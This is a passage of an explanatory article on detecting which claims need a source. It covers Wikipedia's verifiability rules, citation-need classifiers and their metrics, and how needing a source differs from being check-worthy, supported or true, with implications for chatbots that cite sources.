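# Detecting factual claims that need a source, and its use in language models that cite or hedge

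## Sources, factual claims and Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag

A claim has citation need if, under a community's rules, it should have a source where it appears. Wikipedia's volunteer editors make this judgment all the time when they add sources to some sentences, leave others without one, and mark others "citation needed". Researchers have used those decisions to train citation-need classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that a sentence needs a source. They built these programs for Wikipedia, but the same judgment comes up whenever a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes factual prose.

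A chatbot might write, without a source, "Lichens cover about 8 percent of the Earth's land surface." A reader can ask whether this sentence makes a factual claim, whether it needs a source, whether a given source supports it, and whether it is true. The answer to one of these questions does not always determine the answers to the others.

The chatbot's sentence about lichens is a checkable factual claim, since satellite images and ground surveys could in principle show it to be right or wrong. It also needs a source by Wikipedia's standards, because it is a statistic that few readers know and that an editor could well dispute. Sources are easy to find. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) found some version of the figure in 76 peer-reviewed articles, 13 books and other academic documents, and 37 items in popular media. Of the popular items, 34 cite nothing. The academic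 citations trace back to a 1987 conference paper by Larson himself and a 1995 letter by the lichenologist Vernon Ahmadjian. Neither strictly supports the chatbot's sentence, because both concern the land that lichens *dominate* rather than the land they cover. Some later papers that changed the wording would support it.

Nobody knows whether the figure is correct, because no one has done the global survey that could settle it. Ahmadjian mentioned it without evidence in 1974, at a seminar for graduate students, including Larson. Larson repeated it in a talk in 1986 and published it the next year without naming Ahmadjian. Ahmadjian later cited Larson for it, evidently without realizing that the number was his own.

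A citation-need classifier predicts only whether a sentence needs a source. Flagging the lichen figure would be correct even if the figure were exact.

### The verifiability policy

Wikipedia had a formal rule on sources by 2003, according to *Wikipedia and the Representation of Reality* (McDowell and Vetter, 2022). Under its verifiability policy, a reliable published source must exist for everything in an article, even if the article doesn't cite one. An editor's own certainty is not enough. Inline citations are required only for quotations, contentious matter about living or recently deceased people, and anything that someone has challenged or that is "likely to be challenged". Wikipedia's information page on inline citations defines them as citations that let the reader connect a particular bit of text with a particular source, most often through a numbered footnote.

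A sentence can therefore lack a footnote without breaking any rule. Whether it needs one often depends on whether it is "likely" to be challenged, so judging citation need partly means predicting what people will do. Wikipedia's "likely to be challenged" essay, which explains the policy but is not itself policy, gives the working definition of "likely" as a greater-than-even chance. Editors guess this chance from their experience of what other editors dispute rather than computing it, and two experienced editors can guess differently.

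The policy is stricter about the source itself, which must "directly support" the material by stating it explicitly, so that the editor doesn't have to infer it. Larson's 1987 paper would fail this test for the chatbot's sentence because of a single verb, while a peer-reviewed article that says "cover" could pass even with no more evidence for the number. The policy page once described the principle as "verifiability, not truth", and the current text still excludes facts that are true but unpublished.

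### The tag and the articles that carry it

Whoever adds or restores material is responsible for finding a source for it. Another editor who finds an uncited claim can add a source, delete the claim or tag it. The tag appears as "[citation needed]" directly after the statement, and McDowell and Vetter date its introduction to 2006. Editors use it to ask other editors for a source, but readers also see it and can take it as a warning. The tool Citation Hunt shows tagged passages to volunteers who want to fix them.

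Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, thought that editors used the tag too readily. In a mailing-list message of May 2006, he wrote that they should "aggressively" remove speculative "I heard it somewhere" material unless someone could source it. Current policy is milder and lets editors use the tag as an interim step before removal, but they should still delete unsourced contentious material about living people immediately. Datasets built from the tags may therefore miss some of the most harmful unsourced claims, because editors should delete them before anyone tags them.

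Editors also have separate tags for other sourcing problems. They use "verification needed" to request a check that a source supports the text, and "failed verification" when someone has checked and found that it does not. "Citation needed" means only that a source is missing and an editor wanted one.

The number of English Wikipedia articles with a "citation needed" tag grew from more than 350,000 in February 2019 (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019, *Citation Needed*) to more than 550,000 by September 2025 (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*). The English edition had around 7 million articles in December 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, so roughly one article in thirteen carries the tag.

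These counts do not reliably measure how badly sourced Wikipedia is, because a tag appears only where somebody noticed a gap and chose to mark it. Redi and colleagues suspect that many gaps go unmarked. Articles with no references at all have become much rarer. *Unreferenced articles backlog drive* (SunloungerFrog, 2026), an account by a Wikipedia editor in the community's newspaper, reports a fall from 314,663 such articles in December 2010 to about 39,000 in early 2026. One automated program contributed substantially to the 2010 peak by adding some 110,000 articles to the list about a year earlier. A rising count can therefore mean either worse sourcing or more diligent tagging.

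Featured articles are the best-sourced part of Wikipedia, or at least the part editors have checked most carefully. Editors sort articles into quality classes, from "stub" for very short articles to "featured", which requires a review by other editors. One criterion for featured articles is that their claims are verifiable against high-quality sources, with inline citations "where appropriate". Baigutanova and colleagues found 6,508 featured articles in the English edition as of May 2024, less than 0.1% of the total.

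Researchers usually take their training sentences from featured articles. Of the roughly 1.2 million sentences that Baigutanova and colleagues extracted from the English ones, only 57 percent had a citation. But reviewers have gone over these articles, so an uncited sentence is more likely than one elsewhere on Wikipedia to have been left that way because someone judged that it needed no source.

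### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. A citation-need classifier sorts sentences into those that need a source and those that don't, often using the neighbouring sentences and section title as well. It learns from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. Researchers collect sentences and label each one, typically 1 if an editor gave it a source and 0 if not, and remove the footnotes so that the program cannot simply look for them. The program turns the words into numbers and combines these using many adjustable weights to produce a probability that the label is 1. A training procedure compares that probability with the actual label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch of sentences.

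Baigutanova and colleagues trained their classifier on 100,000 sentences, going through the whole set three times. They tested it on 30,000 sentences from articles kept out of the training data. This separation matters because a classifier can do very well on sentences it has in effect memorized.

Since the output is a probability, someone has to choose a threshold above which the program flags a sentence. Suppose that 100 sentences go in, that 40 of them need a source, and that the program flags 50:

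| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a source | 30 | 10 |
| Does not need one | 20 | 40 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really need a source: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of source-needing sentences that the program catches: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and costs precision, because the program then flags more of everything. F1 combines the two in a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that sits nearer to the lower one:

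F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Some researchers, including Redi and colleagues, also compute F1 for the sentences that need no source and average the two scores, so F1 scores from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

Accuracy is the share of all sentences that the program classifies correctly, here 30 plus 40 out of 100, or 0.70. It depends heavily on how many of the sentences need a source. If only 5 in 100 did, a program that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate but would miss all 5.

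AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen sentence that needs a source than to a randomly chosen sentence that does not. The 40 and 60 sentences above make 2,400 such pairs. If the sentence that needs a source gets the higher probability in 1,800 of them, the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold because it measures only the ranking, but a person who uses the program still has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines the precision and recall.

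F1 alone can be misleading. Baigutanova and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, without training it for the task. Its recall was 0.89 and its F1 was 0.65, close to the 0.70 of the classifier they deployed, but its accuracy was 0.52 and its AUC 0.56, barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B flagged nearly every sentence. The figures imply that about half of the test sentences needed a source, and on such a test a program that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

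### Why the matter arises for language models

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce fluent factual prose whether or not a source supports it. A model could easily pick up the lichen figure in training because the figure is short, plausible and often repeated, and most of the popular pages that repeat it give no source for the model to learn with it. On Wikipedia, another editor may ask where the number came from. A chatbot's reader usually has no other editor checking the answer, and can't tell from the wording which sentences have good evidence behind them and which have none.

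Grounding means tying what a model says to sources that a reader can consult. Many chatbots now do this by searching for documents, often on Wikipedia, and linking to them in the answer. But a cited source may not support the claim it is attached to. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split the sentences of 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people into single claims and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the cited pages supported each one. In the main text of the articles, 26.5 percent of the claims they checked had no support in their cited sources.

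That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Walden and colleagues could check only freely available sources, and Wikipedia's biographies rely heavily on books and paywalled articles. It is also hard to judge whether a source supports a claim. In a pilot with 160 claims, human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Still, editors had already given these sentences a source, and Wikipedia is one of the most closely watched reference works. An unopened link in a chatbot's answer deserves no more trust than these citations.

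Not every sentence needs a source. Links on every line would make an answer hard to read, and a sentence such as "Here is a short summary" has nothing to cite. A model that grounds its answers in sources therefore has to identify the claims that need one and handle those for which it finds none. A Wikipedia editor who finds no source can tag the claim or delete it. A model can also leave the claim out, or it can hedge by wording the claim with less than full confidence.

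## Which claims need a source, and why

Wikipedia's phrase "likely to be challenged" is little help to an editor deciding whether a particular sentence needs a source. Redi and colleagues tried to identify the reasons editors use and listed 13, eight for giving a sentence a source and five for leaving it without one.

### The thirteen reasons

Each example of a reason to cite paraphrases a sentence from a featured article.

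| Reason to cite | What the sentence contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A direct quotation or close paraphrase of a source | A television writer said that he created a show's catchphrases by accident |
| Statistics | Statistics or data | A storm damaged 101,241 homes in Florida and destroyed about 63,000 more |
| Controversial | A surprising or potentially controversial claim, such as a conspiracy theory | Queen Victoria's seclusion undid some of Prince Albert's work to remodel the monarchy |
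| Opinion | Somebody's subjective opinion or idea | People who played a video game claimed that its humour kept them going |
| Private life | A claim about someone's private life, such as a date of birth | Hugh Jackman's mother took him to Norwich City's football ground as a child |
| Scientific | A technical or scientific claim | In a simplified setting, physicists can study quantum gravity with familiar methods |
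| Historical | General or historical facts that are not common knowledge | Charles III of Spain commissioned Anton Raphael Mengs to paint a ceiling in Madrid's royal palace |
| Other | Anything else, which the labeller has to describe | DC Comics approached the writer Paul Dini in about 2007 about a Batman video game |

The lichen figure could go under statistics or under scientific, and the list has no rule for which comes first.

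For the reasons not to cite, the Paris example comes from Wikipedia's essay on when to cite. The *Avatar* example comes from *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* by Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), who collected sentences from featured articles in 18 languages.

| Reason not to cite | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
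| Common knowledge | The sentence contains only common knowledge, such as established historical or observable facts | Paris is the capital of France |
| Lead section | The sentence stands in the article's opening section, and a later section has the source | An article on a storm opens with the damage in round numbers and gives exact counts, with a footnote, further down |
| Plot | The sentence describes the plot or a character of the book or film that the article is about | In *Avatar*, scientists control hybrid bodies to explore Pandora |
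| Already cited | The paragraph or article has a source for the same claims elsewhere | The second of three sentences that all draw on one book, with the footnote after the third |
| Other | Anything else, which the labeller has to describe | A sentence that only announces the list after it |

### How Redi and colleagues built the list

An editor who adds a "citation needed" tag can type a reason into a free-text field. Redi and colleagues collected this text from more than 200,000 tags on the English Wikipedia, averaged numerical representations of the words in each reason, and used a program to sort the results into ten clusters. The clusters did not consistently show why a claim needed a source, so the researchers discarded the text. Editors had often used the field to report broken links or unreliable sources, record the date, or give a very general explanation.

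The researchers condensed Wikipedia's written guidance on sourcing into 28 rules. They started from the verifiability policy in the English, French and Italian editions and followed its links to subsidiary rules, style guides and lists of best practice. Some of the 28 rules name kinds of claim that need a source, such as scientific or counter-intuitive ones. Others name circumstances in which editors should leave the source out.

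They also asked 36 editors (18 from the English edition, 7 from the French and 11 from the Italian) to decide whether highlighted sentences in featured articles needed a source. The editors saw the articles without their footnotes and explained each decision in their own words. Clustering these explanations added more reasons to the list.

The taxonomy therefore rests on official rules and on what a few dozen volunteers wrote when asked, and both may differ from what motivates editors in practice. Redi and colleagues cite research by Andrea Forte's group, who found that editors add sources mainly to protect information they expect others to remove. The 13 reasons do not include the risk of removal, although it is close to what "likely to be challenged" means.

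### Labelling sentences with reasons

To test their list of reasons, Redi and colleagues gave it to 35 English Wikipedia editors as a drop-down menu. The editors supplied 502 labels for sentences from featured articles, again shown without footnotes. A software bug made some labels invalid, but in the valid ones, editors judged that 255 sentences needed a source and 80 did not. They chose "historical", "quotation" or "scientific" as the reason for about 80 percent of the 255.

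Few editors chose "other", and Redi and colleagues take this as a sign that the taxonomy is robust. It would be a weak sign even with more data, since people given a list tend to pick one of the named options.

The researchers then took 166 of the sentences to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three crowdworkers saw each sentence, were told that the original had a source, and picked one of the eight reasons to cite. Redi and colleagues did not ask them whether the sentence needed a source, because they thought that judging this required experience editing Wikipedia.

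Average agreement between the workers was 0.63. Redi and colleagues compare this with 0.125, the level that workers would reach by picking among eight reasons at random. That comparison is too generous, because some reasons are much more common than others. Suppose that three reasons account for 80 percent of the choices, as they did among the editors, and that the other five share the rest. Two people who guessed in those proportions would pick the same reason at least 22 percent of the time:

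3 × (0.8 / 3)² + 5 × (0.2 / 5)² = 0.22

An agreement of 0.63 is still far above that. The workers also mostly matched the editors on historical, quotation, scientific and statistical sentences. Agreement was worst on opinions, possibly because the workers had not seen the preceding sentences, which can show whose view a sentence reports.

After this result, Redi and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 4,000 more sentences from featured articles. *Citation Reason Dataset* (Redi, Morgan and Taraborelli, 2019) includes three workers' votes for each sentence, and each vote is for a single reason. All of the sentences already had a source, so the dataset doesn't cover the five reasons not to cite.

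### Predicting the reason

Redi and colleagues next tried to predict the reason automatically. They took the network they had trained to decide whether a sentence needs a source and replaced its last layer with one that divides a total probability of 1 among the eight reasons. They trained it on half of the corpus and tested it on the rest.

The F1 score was 0.61 for historical sentences, 0.59 for scientific ones and 0.52 for quotations. It was only 0.20 for statistics, 0.15 for opinion, 0.09 for private life, 0.07 for "other" and 0.04 for controversial claims. The model identified about one in fifty controversial claims (recall 0.02).

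Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) described this as reasonable accuracy, with a precision of 0.62, in *Can machine learning uncover Wikipedia's missing "citation needed" tags?*, which they wrote for Wikipedia's editors. That figure is for scientific sentences, the highest of the eight categories, and the average was 0.30.

They blame the small number of sentences and the large number of categories. This is surely part of the explanation, since the model did best on the three most common reasons. But more data might not improve results on the controversial category. Nothing in the wording of the sentence about Victoria's seclusion shows that it is disputed, so recognizing the dispute requires knowing what historians think.

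The low score for statistics is more surprising, because a program can easily spot a number. But numbers probably appear in many other kinds of sentences too. In the English sentences of Quaremba and colleagues, 39 percent of those that need a source contain a numeric expression, compared with 17 percent of those that don't. Many of these numbers will be dates in historical sentences or measurements in scientific ones.

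Training the network first to predict whether editors cite a sentence barely helped it predict why, raising average F1 from 0.27 to 0.28. A program can apparently learn a good deal about which sentences editors cite without learning much about their reasons.

### Common knowledge

Editors have long argued about citing the obvious, and have written two essays with opposite titles. They began one of them, *You don't need to cite that the sky is blue*, in 2007, and the Signpost reprinted it in *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022). The essay describes a real demand for a source for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. It also gives the hypothetical example of an editor who decides that the sky is really aqua, produces spectrographic analyses to prove it, and insists on equally good sources for "blue". According to the essay, such pedantry is sometimes useful but often just disruptive,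 and nobody needs to verify what is patently obvious.

The opposing essay is *You do need to cite that the sky is blue*. Redi and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously, which is that the sky sometimes doesn't look blue. A statement that everybody accepts may hold only under certain conditions, which a good source would give.

Legal scholars have a similar dispute with the students who edit law reviews. Kochan (2026), in *Obviousness*, complains that these editors demand footnotes for points so obvious that nobody may ever have published them, since stating the obvious does not help scholars get tenure or journalists get clicks. He offers his own essay as a source to cite for such points, much as the law professor Orin Kerr did in 2012 with a two-paragraph essay.

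Wikipedia could not accept a footnote like that, because its policy requires a source to support the particular statement directly. Still, as Kochan points out, a missing source can mean that a claim is doubtful or that it was too dull for anyone to publish, and this applies to Wikipedia too. He also accepts that an author who calls something obvious may be wrong, and wants critics to say so after publication. Wikipedia largely works this way, since an uncited sentence can stand until somebody objects.

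Whether a claim is obvious depends on the reader. The essay on when to cite exempts "general" common knowledge, which the average adult recognizes as true, and "subject-specific" common knowledge, which someone familiar with the topic recognizes. Its example of the second kind is that a computer's processor is the component that executes instructions. Many adults could not confirm this, and they are the people most likely to look up "processor", so under the exemption some readers who could use a source don't get one. The exemption makes sense only if citations are meant to settle challenges, which are more likely to come from people who know the subject.

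Kochan notes that an American judge may accept a fact without evidence if people generally know it within the court's territorial jurisdiction. The rule specifies the audience, so a fact about local geography could need proof in one town but not in another.

Applying the taxonomy's "historical" and "common knowledge" categories also requires deciding what readers know. The "historical" reason for citing covers facts that are not common knowledge, while the "common knowledge" exemption covers established historical facts. "Historical" is one of the most common reasons for citing a claim.

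In practice, writers may rarely give common knowledge as a reason for omitting a source. In early 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, tested a prompt on 11 language editions. The prompt asked inexperienced editors for a source when they were about to publish more than 50 new characters without one. They could decline and give a reason, and Wikimedia's design included the option "The information I'm adding is widely known." Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reports that 6.6 percent of contributors declined because they thought no source was needed, the least common of the available reasons. But newcomers may not know that common knowledge is exempt, and few people edit an encyclopedia to add facts that everyone knows.

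### Plots, leads and sentences with several claims

Quaremba and colleagues compare the *Avatar* sentence with one from the article on London that gives the city's gross regional product as £503 billion in 2019. The London sentence needs a source because it is a statistic, while the *Avatar* sentence doesn't need one, because its source is evidently the film.

The source of the *Avatar* sentence is the film, which the article's title identifies. If an editor copied the sentence into an article about science fiction without naming the film, readers could no longer tell where it came from. Even within an article about a series, the exemption has limits, and the essay on when to cite recommends naming the episode or issue. This also helps if other editors suspect that a plot summary includes interpretation.

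Lead sections are less clear-cut. The taxonomy exempts a sentence in the lead if the body of the article has the source. According to the essay on when to cite, leads have no special exemption, but people challenge them less because they tend to be more general. Contentious material about living people always needs a source, even in the lead.

Editors seem to cite sources less often in the lead section, at least in Wikipedia's featured articles. Redi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between a sentence being in the lead and having a citation, while the most strongly correlated words, such as "say", reached only 0.11. They probably overestimated the difference between leads and other sections, because they took uncited sentences only from paragraphs with no citations.

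Sentences that make several claims can also be hard to label, because they may need a source for more than one reason. Redi and colleagues' form allowed only one reason per sentence, and when crowdworkers and editors disagreed about it, the sentence often contained more than one kind of claim. One such sentence quotes the American commander Clark on the "Indian War", then says that he prepared campaigns against Detroit in 1779 and 1780 and called both off for lack of men. The crowdworkers labelled it a quotation and the editors labelled it historical, and both labels were correct.

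This is a bigger problem for the reason than for the yes-or-no label. A sentence needs a source if any one of its claims does, so people can agree on "yes" while thinking of different claims. Longer sentences can contain more claims, which fits Quaremba and colleagues' finding that sentences labelled as needing a source were longer on average in all 18 languages. But an editor can't tell from a "yes" which part to look up, and a footnote at the end of the Clark sentence might cover only the quotation.

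### Whether the need belongs to the sentence

Whether a sentence needs a source depends on its context as well as its wording, though for a few kinds of claim the wording is almost enough to decide. Wikipedia requires a source for a quotation wherever it appears, and a reader can often recognize a quotation from the quotation marks or a verb such as "said".

I think, however, that whether a sentence needs a citation depends on where it appears and who reads it, because most of the hard cases depend on one or the other. The plot sentence is exempt only in the film's own article. A sentence that relies on its neighbour's footnote needs its own if somebody deletes the neighbour. Whether the processor sentence needs a source depends on what readers already know.

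The taxonomy's reasons to cite mostly describe what a sentence contains, while its reasons not to cite mostly describe where the sentence appears or what its readers know. The 4,000-sentence corpus can't show whether content alone determines the need for a source, because its labels cover only the reasons to cite, and the workers chose among them with that need already assumed.

Readers only partly agree with Wikipedia editors about which sentences need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one should have a citation. They chose medical sentences more often than sentences from any of the other seven categories. They chose sentences with numbers 61.9 percent of the time and sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed" 58.7 percent of the time, where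 50 percent would mean no preference. They chose sentences with a person's name 51.7 percent of the time, although Wikipedia is especially strict about claims about living people.

These numbers do not measure how often readers and editors disagree about a sentence. Editors had tagged every sentence in the study for some fault, so a "citation needed" sentence was often paired with one they considered dubious or unclear. Only one person judged each pair, so the study does not show how much readers differ from one another.

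A program that is given only the *Avatar* sentence has to assign it the same probability of needing a source in the film's own article and in a general one, so it will get one of them wrong at any threshold. The section title and neighbouring sentences can supply some of the missing context, but information about the readers is harder to supply. Within one edition of Wikipedia, a classifier can learn the editors' usual assumptions about readers from the training labels, but a chatbot may give the same sentence about lichens to a schoolchild and to a lichenologist.

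## How needing a source differs from being checkable, supported or true

The chatbot's sentence about lichens may need a source for one reader and not for another, but it is equally true or false for both. People who build programs for checking text have to distinguish five properties of a claim: needing a source, being checkable, being check-worthy, being supported by a given source, and being true. The vocabulary makes this harder, because "verifiable" on Wikipedia means that a reliable source exists, while in fact-checking research it usually means that evidence could settle whether a claim is true.

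A sentence is checkable if evidence could show it to be true or false, even if nobody has that evidence yet, as with the lichen figure.

A checkable claim is check-worthy if it deserves a fact-checker's effort. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, describe this as a decision about where to direct human work. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) adds that the claim must be able to affect or interest the general public, so a claim can become check-worthy when it spreads and stop being check-worthy when people lose interest.

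Whether a claim needs a citation depends on a community's rules and on where the claim appears. Support depends on the particular source, so one page can support a claim that another does not. A claim's truth depends only on how the world is, not on what anyone has published.

According to Struß and colleagues, fact-checkers pick out check-worthy claims, look for earlier fact-checks of the same claims, gather evidence, decide how far each claim is true, and write an article explaining the verdict. A claim must be checkable to be picked out in the first step. Fact-checkers assess support when they compare the claim with the evidence, and they judge its truth when they reach a verdict. The need for a citation arises before any of these steps, while somebody is writing or editing the text, and the writer has to supply the source.

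### Sentences that have one property and lack another

| Sentence | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "I was Governor of Georgia for four years," in a presidential debate | Checkable | Check-worthy |
| The financial crisis of 2008 was the worst since the Great Depression, in the lead of an article that gives the source further down | Check-worthy | Citation need where it stands |
| Joe Hipp was the first Native American boxer to fight for the World Boxing Association's heavyweight title, with a footnote to a page that never mentions him | Citation need and truth | Support from the cited page |
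| Thomas Dewey won the US presidential election of 1948, with a footnote to the *Chicago Daily Tribune* of 3 November 1948 | Support from the cited page | Truth |
| Paris is the capital of France, with no footnote | Truth, and support from any atlas | Citation need |

In the Hipp example, which is real, the Wikipedia footnote led to a page that mentioned neither Hipp nor boxing, according to Meta's *How AI could help make Wikipedia entries more accurate* (2022). A 2015 article in the *Great Falls Tribune* does call him the first Native American to challenge for the world heavyweight championship, but the passage doesn't name the World Boxing Association, so a strict editor might want a better source.

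The *Chicago Daily Tribune* went to press before the votes were counted and printed the false headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". Wikipedia's editors can keep such a claim out of an article without direct access to the truth. Under the site's verifiability policy, a sourced claim is not guaranteed a place, and editors weigh reliable sources against each other when those sources disagree. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false* rejects the idea that the old slogan "verifiability, not truth" meant indifference to truth.

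### What each program needs as input

A citation-need classifier uses only the sentence and its context. If someone changed the lichen figure from 8 percent to 80 percent, both versions would need a source, so a classifier that gave them the same probability would be right about both.

Training does little to teach the program the difference. The labels record whether an editor attached a footnote, and editors of featured articles try to keep out false sentences with or without footnotes. A large language model used as a classifier might still recognize 80 percent as wrong, because it has memorized many facts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) examines how far models can verify claims from memory alone, which is a different task from predicting footnotes.

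A support checker needs the claim and the text of the source. A fact checker starts with the claim and needs a search engine or a collection of documents to find the evidence. Check-worthiness detectors and citation-need classifiers can both work from the sentence and its context alone, which is one reason people treat them as the same thing.

### ClaimBuster and the choice of what to check

The best-known training data for check-worthiness are 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes these data, which are behind ClaimBuster, an automated fact-checking system. Paid coders, most of them students, sorted each sentence into one of three classes, and the researchers relied on the 101 coders who did best on hidden test sentences.

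About 66 percent of the sentences were non-factual, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program." Another 10 percent were factual but unimportant, like the sentence about Georgia. The remaining 24 percent were check-worthy, such as "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times." The coders therefore found about seven in ten of the factual sentences worth checking, and their task was mostly to separate facts from opinions, promises and rhetoric. An encyclopedia contains little of those, so a citation-need classifier mostly has to tell which factual sentences need a source.

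Selecting claims saves a great deal of work. For *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), researchers wanted to match 5,054 debate sentences with 16,636 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already examined. That would have meant 84 million comparisons, so three people first read the sentences and dropped those that all three considered not worth checking, which left 700.

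Which claims are chosen for checking also depends on who chooses them. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compares the sentences that nine news organizations picked from four debates of the 2016 campaign. Each organization followed its own editorial line, and none tried to be exhaustive. A program trained on one organization's choices also learns its editorial preferences.

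CheckThat! is a series of contests in which research teams build programs for the steps of fact-checking. Picking check-worthy claims was a core task in the early editions, but Struß and colleagues describe a 2026 edition that concentrates on later steps. In one task, which is close to Wikipedia's concern with sourcing, the program receives a social media post that mentions a scientific paper without linking to it, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and has to find the paper in a pool of candidates. Fact-checkers want the paper so they can judge its quality and see whether the post reports it correctly.

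Wright and Augenstein (2020) argue in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning* that detecting sentences that need citations, spotting rumours on Twitter and choosing political claims to check are variants of one problem. In their view, all three depend on how factual a sentence is and how likely people are to believe it without checking it. Their view has some merit, since an editor who expects a challenge and a journalist who doubts a politician both ask whether readers should take a sentence on trust. Their method improved results for Wikipedia and Twitter but not for political speeches.

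Needing a source and being worth fact-checking still differ in ordinary cases. The sentence about Charles III of Spain commissioning a ceiling from Anton Raphael Mengs needs a source under Wikipedia's standard, but no fact-checking desk would check it. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) ranks high-stakes claims about society highest and personal stories near the bottom, while a Wikipedia biography needs sources for many details of a person's life. Fact-checkers can also ignore whether a source already appears two sentences later, which can decide whether an editor asks for a citation.

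### What it means for a source to support a claim

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formally define support, which they call "attributable to identified sources". A sentence *s*, read at a given time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* from some collection of documents if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to *P*, *s*."

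The test works only if the sentence is clear by itself. Suppose a chatbot, after naming George Harrison's first solo album, says "he was 25 years old". For the test, this has to be rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a listener can work it out, so the sentence passes. The date on which the sentence is said can also matter. The same passage supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" today, but would not have supported it in 2010.

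This definition allows more inference than Wikipedia's requirement that a source contain the information explicitly, but people can disagree about whether a source meets it. For example, running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the listener knows which films belong to it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a sentence is factual, and they treat source quality separately. By their test, the Dewey sentence is attributable to the *Chicago Daily Tribune*.

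*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a program built mainly at Meta that checks how well sources cited on Wikipedia support the claims they are cited for. SIDE splits the cited page into passages, estimates how well each one supports the claim, and uses the highest score for the whole page. It also searches a collection of 134 million web pages and suggests a replacement if one of them scores higher than the existing source.

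The researchers trained SIDE to rank the sources that editors had chosen above other pages that its search returned, without using any examples of failed citations. They then tested it on a mix of citations that editors had marked "failed verification" and citations from featured articles. At a threshold that caught 15 percent of the failed citations, about 90 percent of the citations that SIDE flagged had failed verification. A much cruder method, based only on how specific the web address was, also did surprisingly well, because many failed citations link to something like a newspaper's home page.

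For the 10 percent of citations that SIDE rated worst, crowdworkers preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70 percent of the time. But they agreed with one another only a little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The workers saw just one passage from each source, which caused errors. Petroni and colleagues re-examined 136 citations for which the workers had found no evidence, and found that the source had no evidence in 41 percent of cases and full evidence in 30 percent.

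In a further trial, Wikipedia users saw the full text of the existing source and of SIDE's first suggestion for claims that SIDE had given low scores. They chose the existing source 16 percent of the time and SIDE's suggestion 26 percent of the time, so in most cases they did not choose one over the other. The trial had only 106 judgments.

SIDE is designed on the assumption that the claim is true, and it searches for the page that best supports it. This makes sense for an editor repairing a footnote, but when a claim is false, SIDE still offers the best supporting page it can find.

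### FEVER and the search for evidence

A program that decides whether a claim is true must consider evidence on both sides. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 short claims for this purpose. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in popular Wikipedia articles and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. Annotators then searched Wikipedia and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

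The program receives only the claim. It has to find the relevant articles, pick out the sentences that matter and choose a label. For the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, it needs one article for the riots' location, Los Angeles County, and another for the county's population rank.

The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label 51 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. When a correct "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the system also found the right evidence, the score fell to 32 percent. The drop shows how much harder the task is when it includes the search for evidence, but the system predates today's language models by years, so its scores are a poor guide to what programs can do now. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* finds that even better models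 are affected by how the evidence is arranged in the input, as well as by whether it is there.

FEVER includes a third label, NotEnoughInfo, because missing support does not make a claim false. According to the annotators' guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can have two citizenships. A claim labelled "Supported" may still be false, because the annotators judged each claim against Wikipedia, which can be wrong.

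Redi and colleagues decided that methods of this kind did not fit the problem of citation need. Such methods treat every sentence they receive as a factual claim, so somebody has to select the claims beforehand.

### Finding the claims in a model's answer

Programs that check text from language models must decide which claims in each answer to check. Two early systems, FActScore and SAFE, split an answer into small claims and treated all of them as checkable. Those claims included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, among them "Longwood House is a place."

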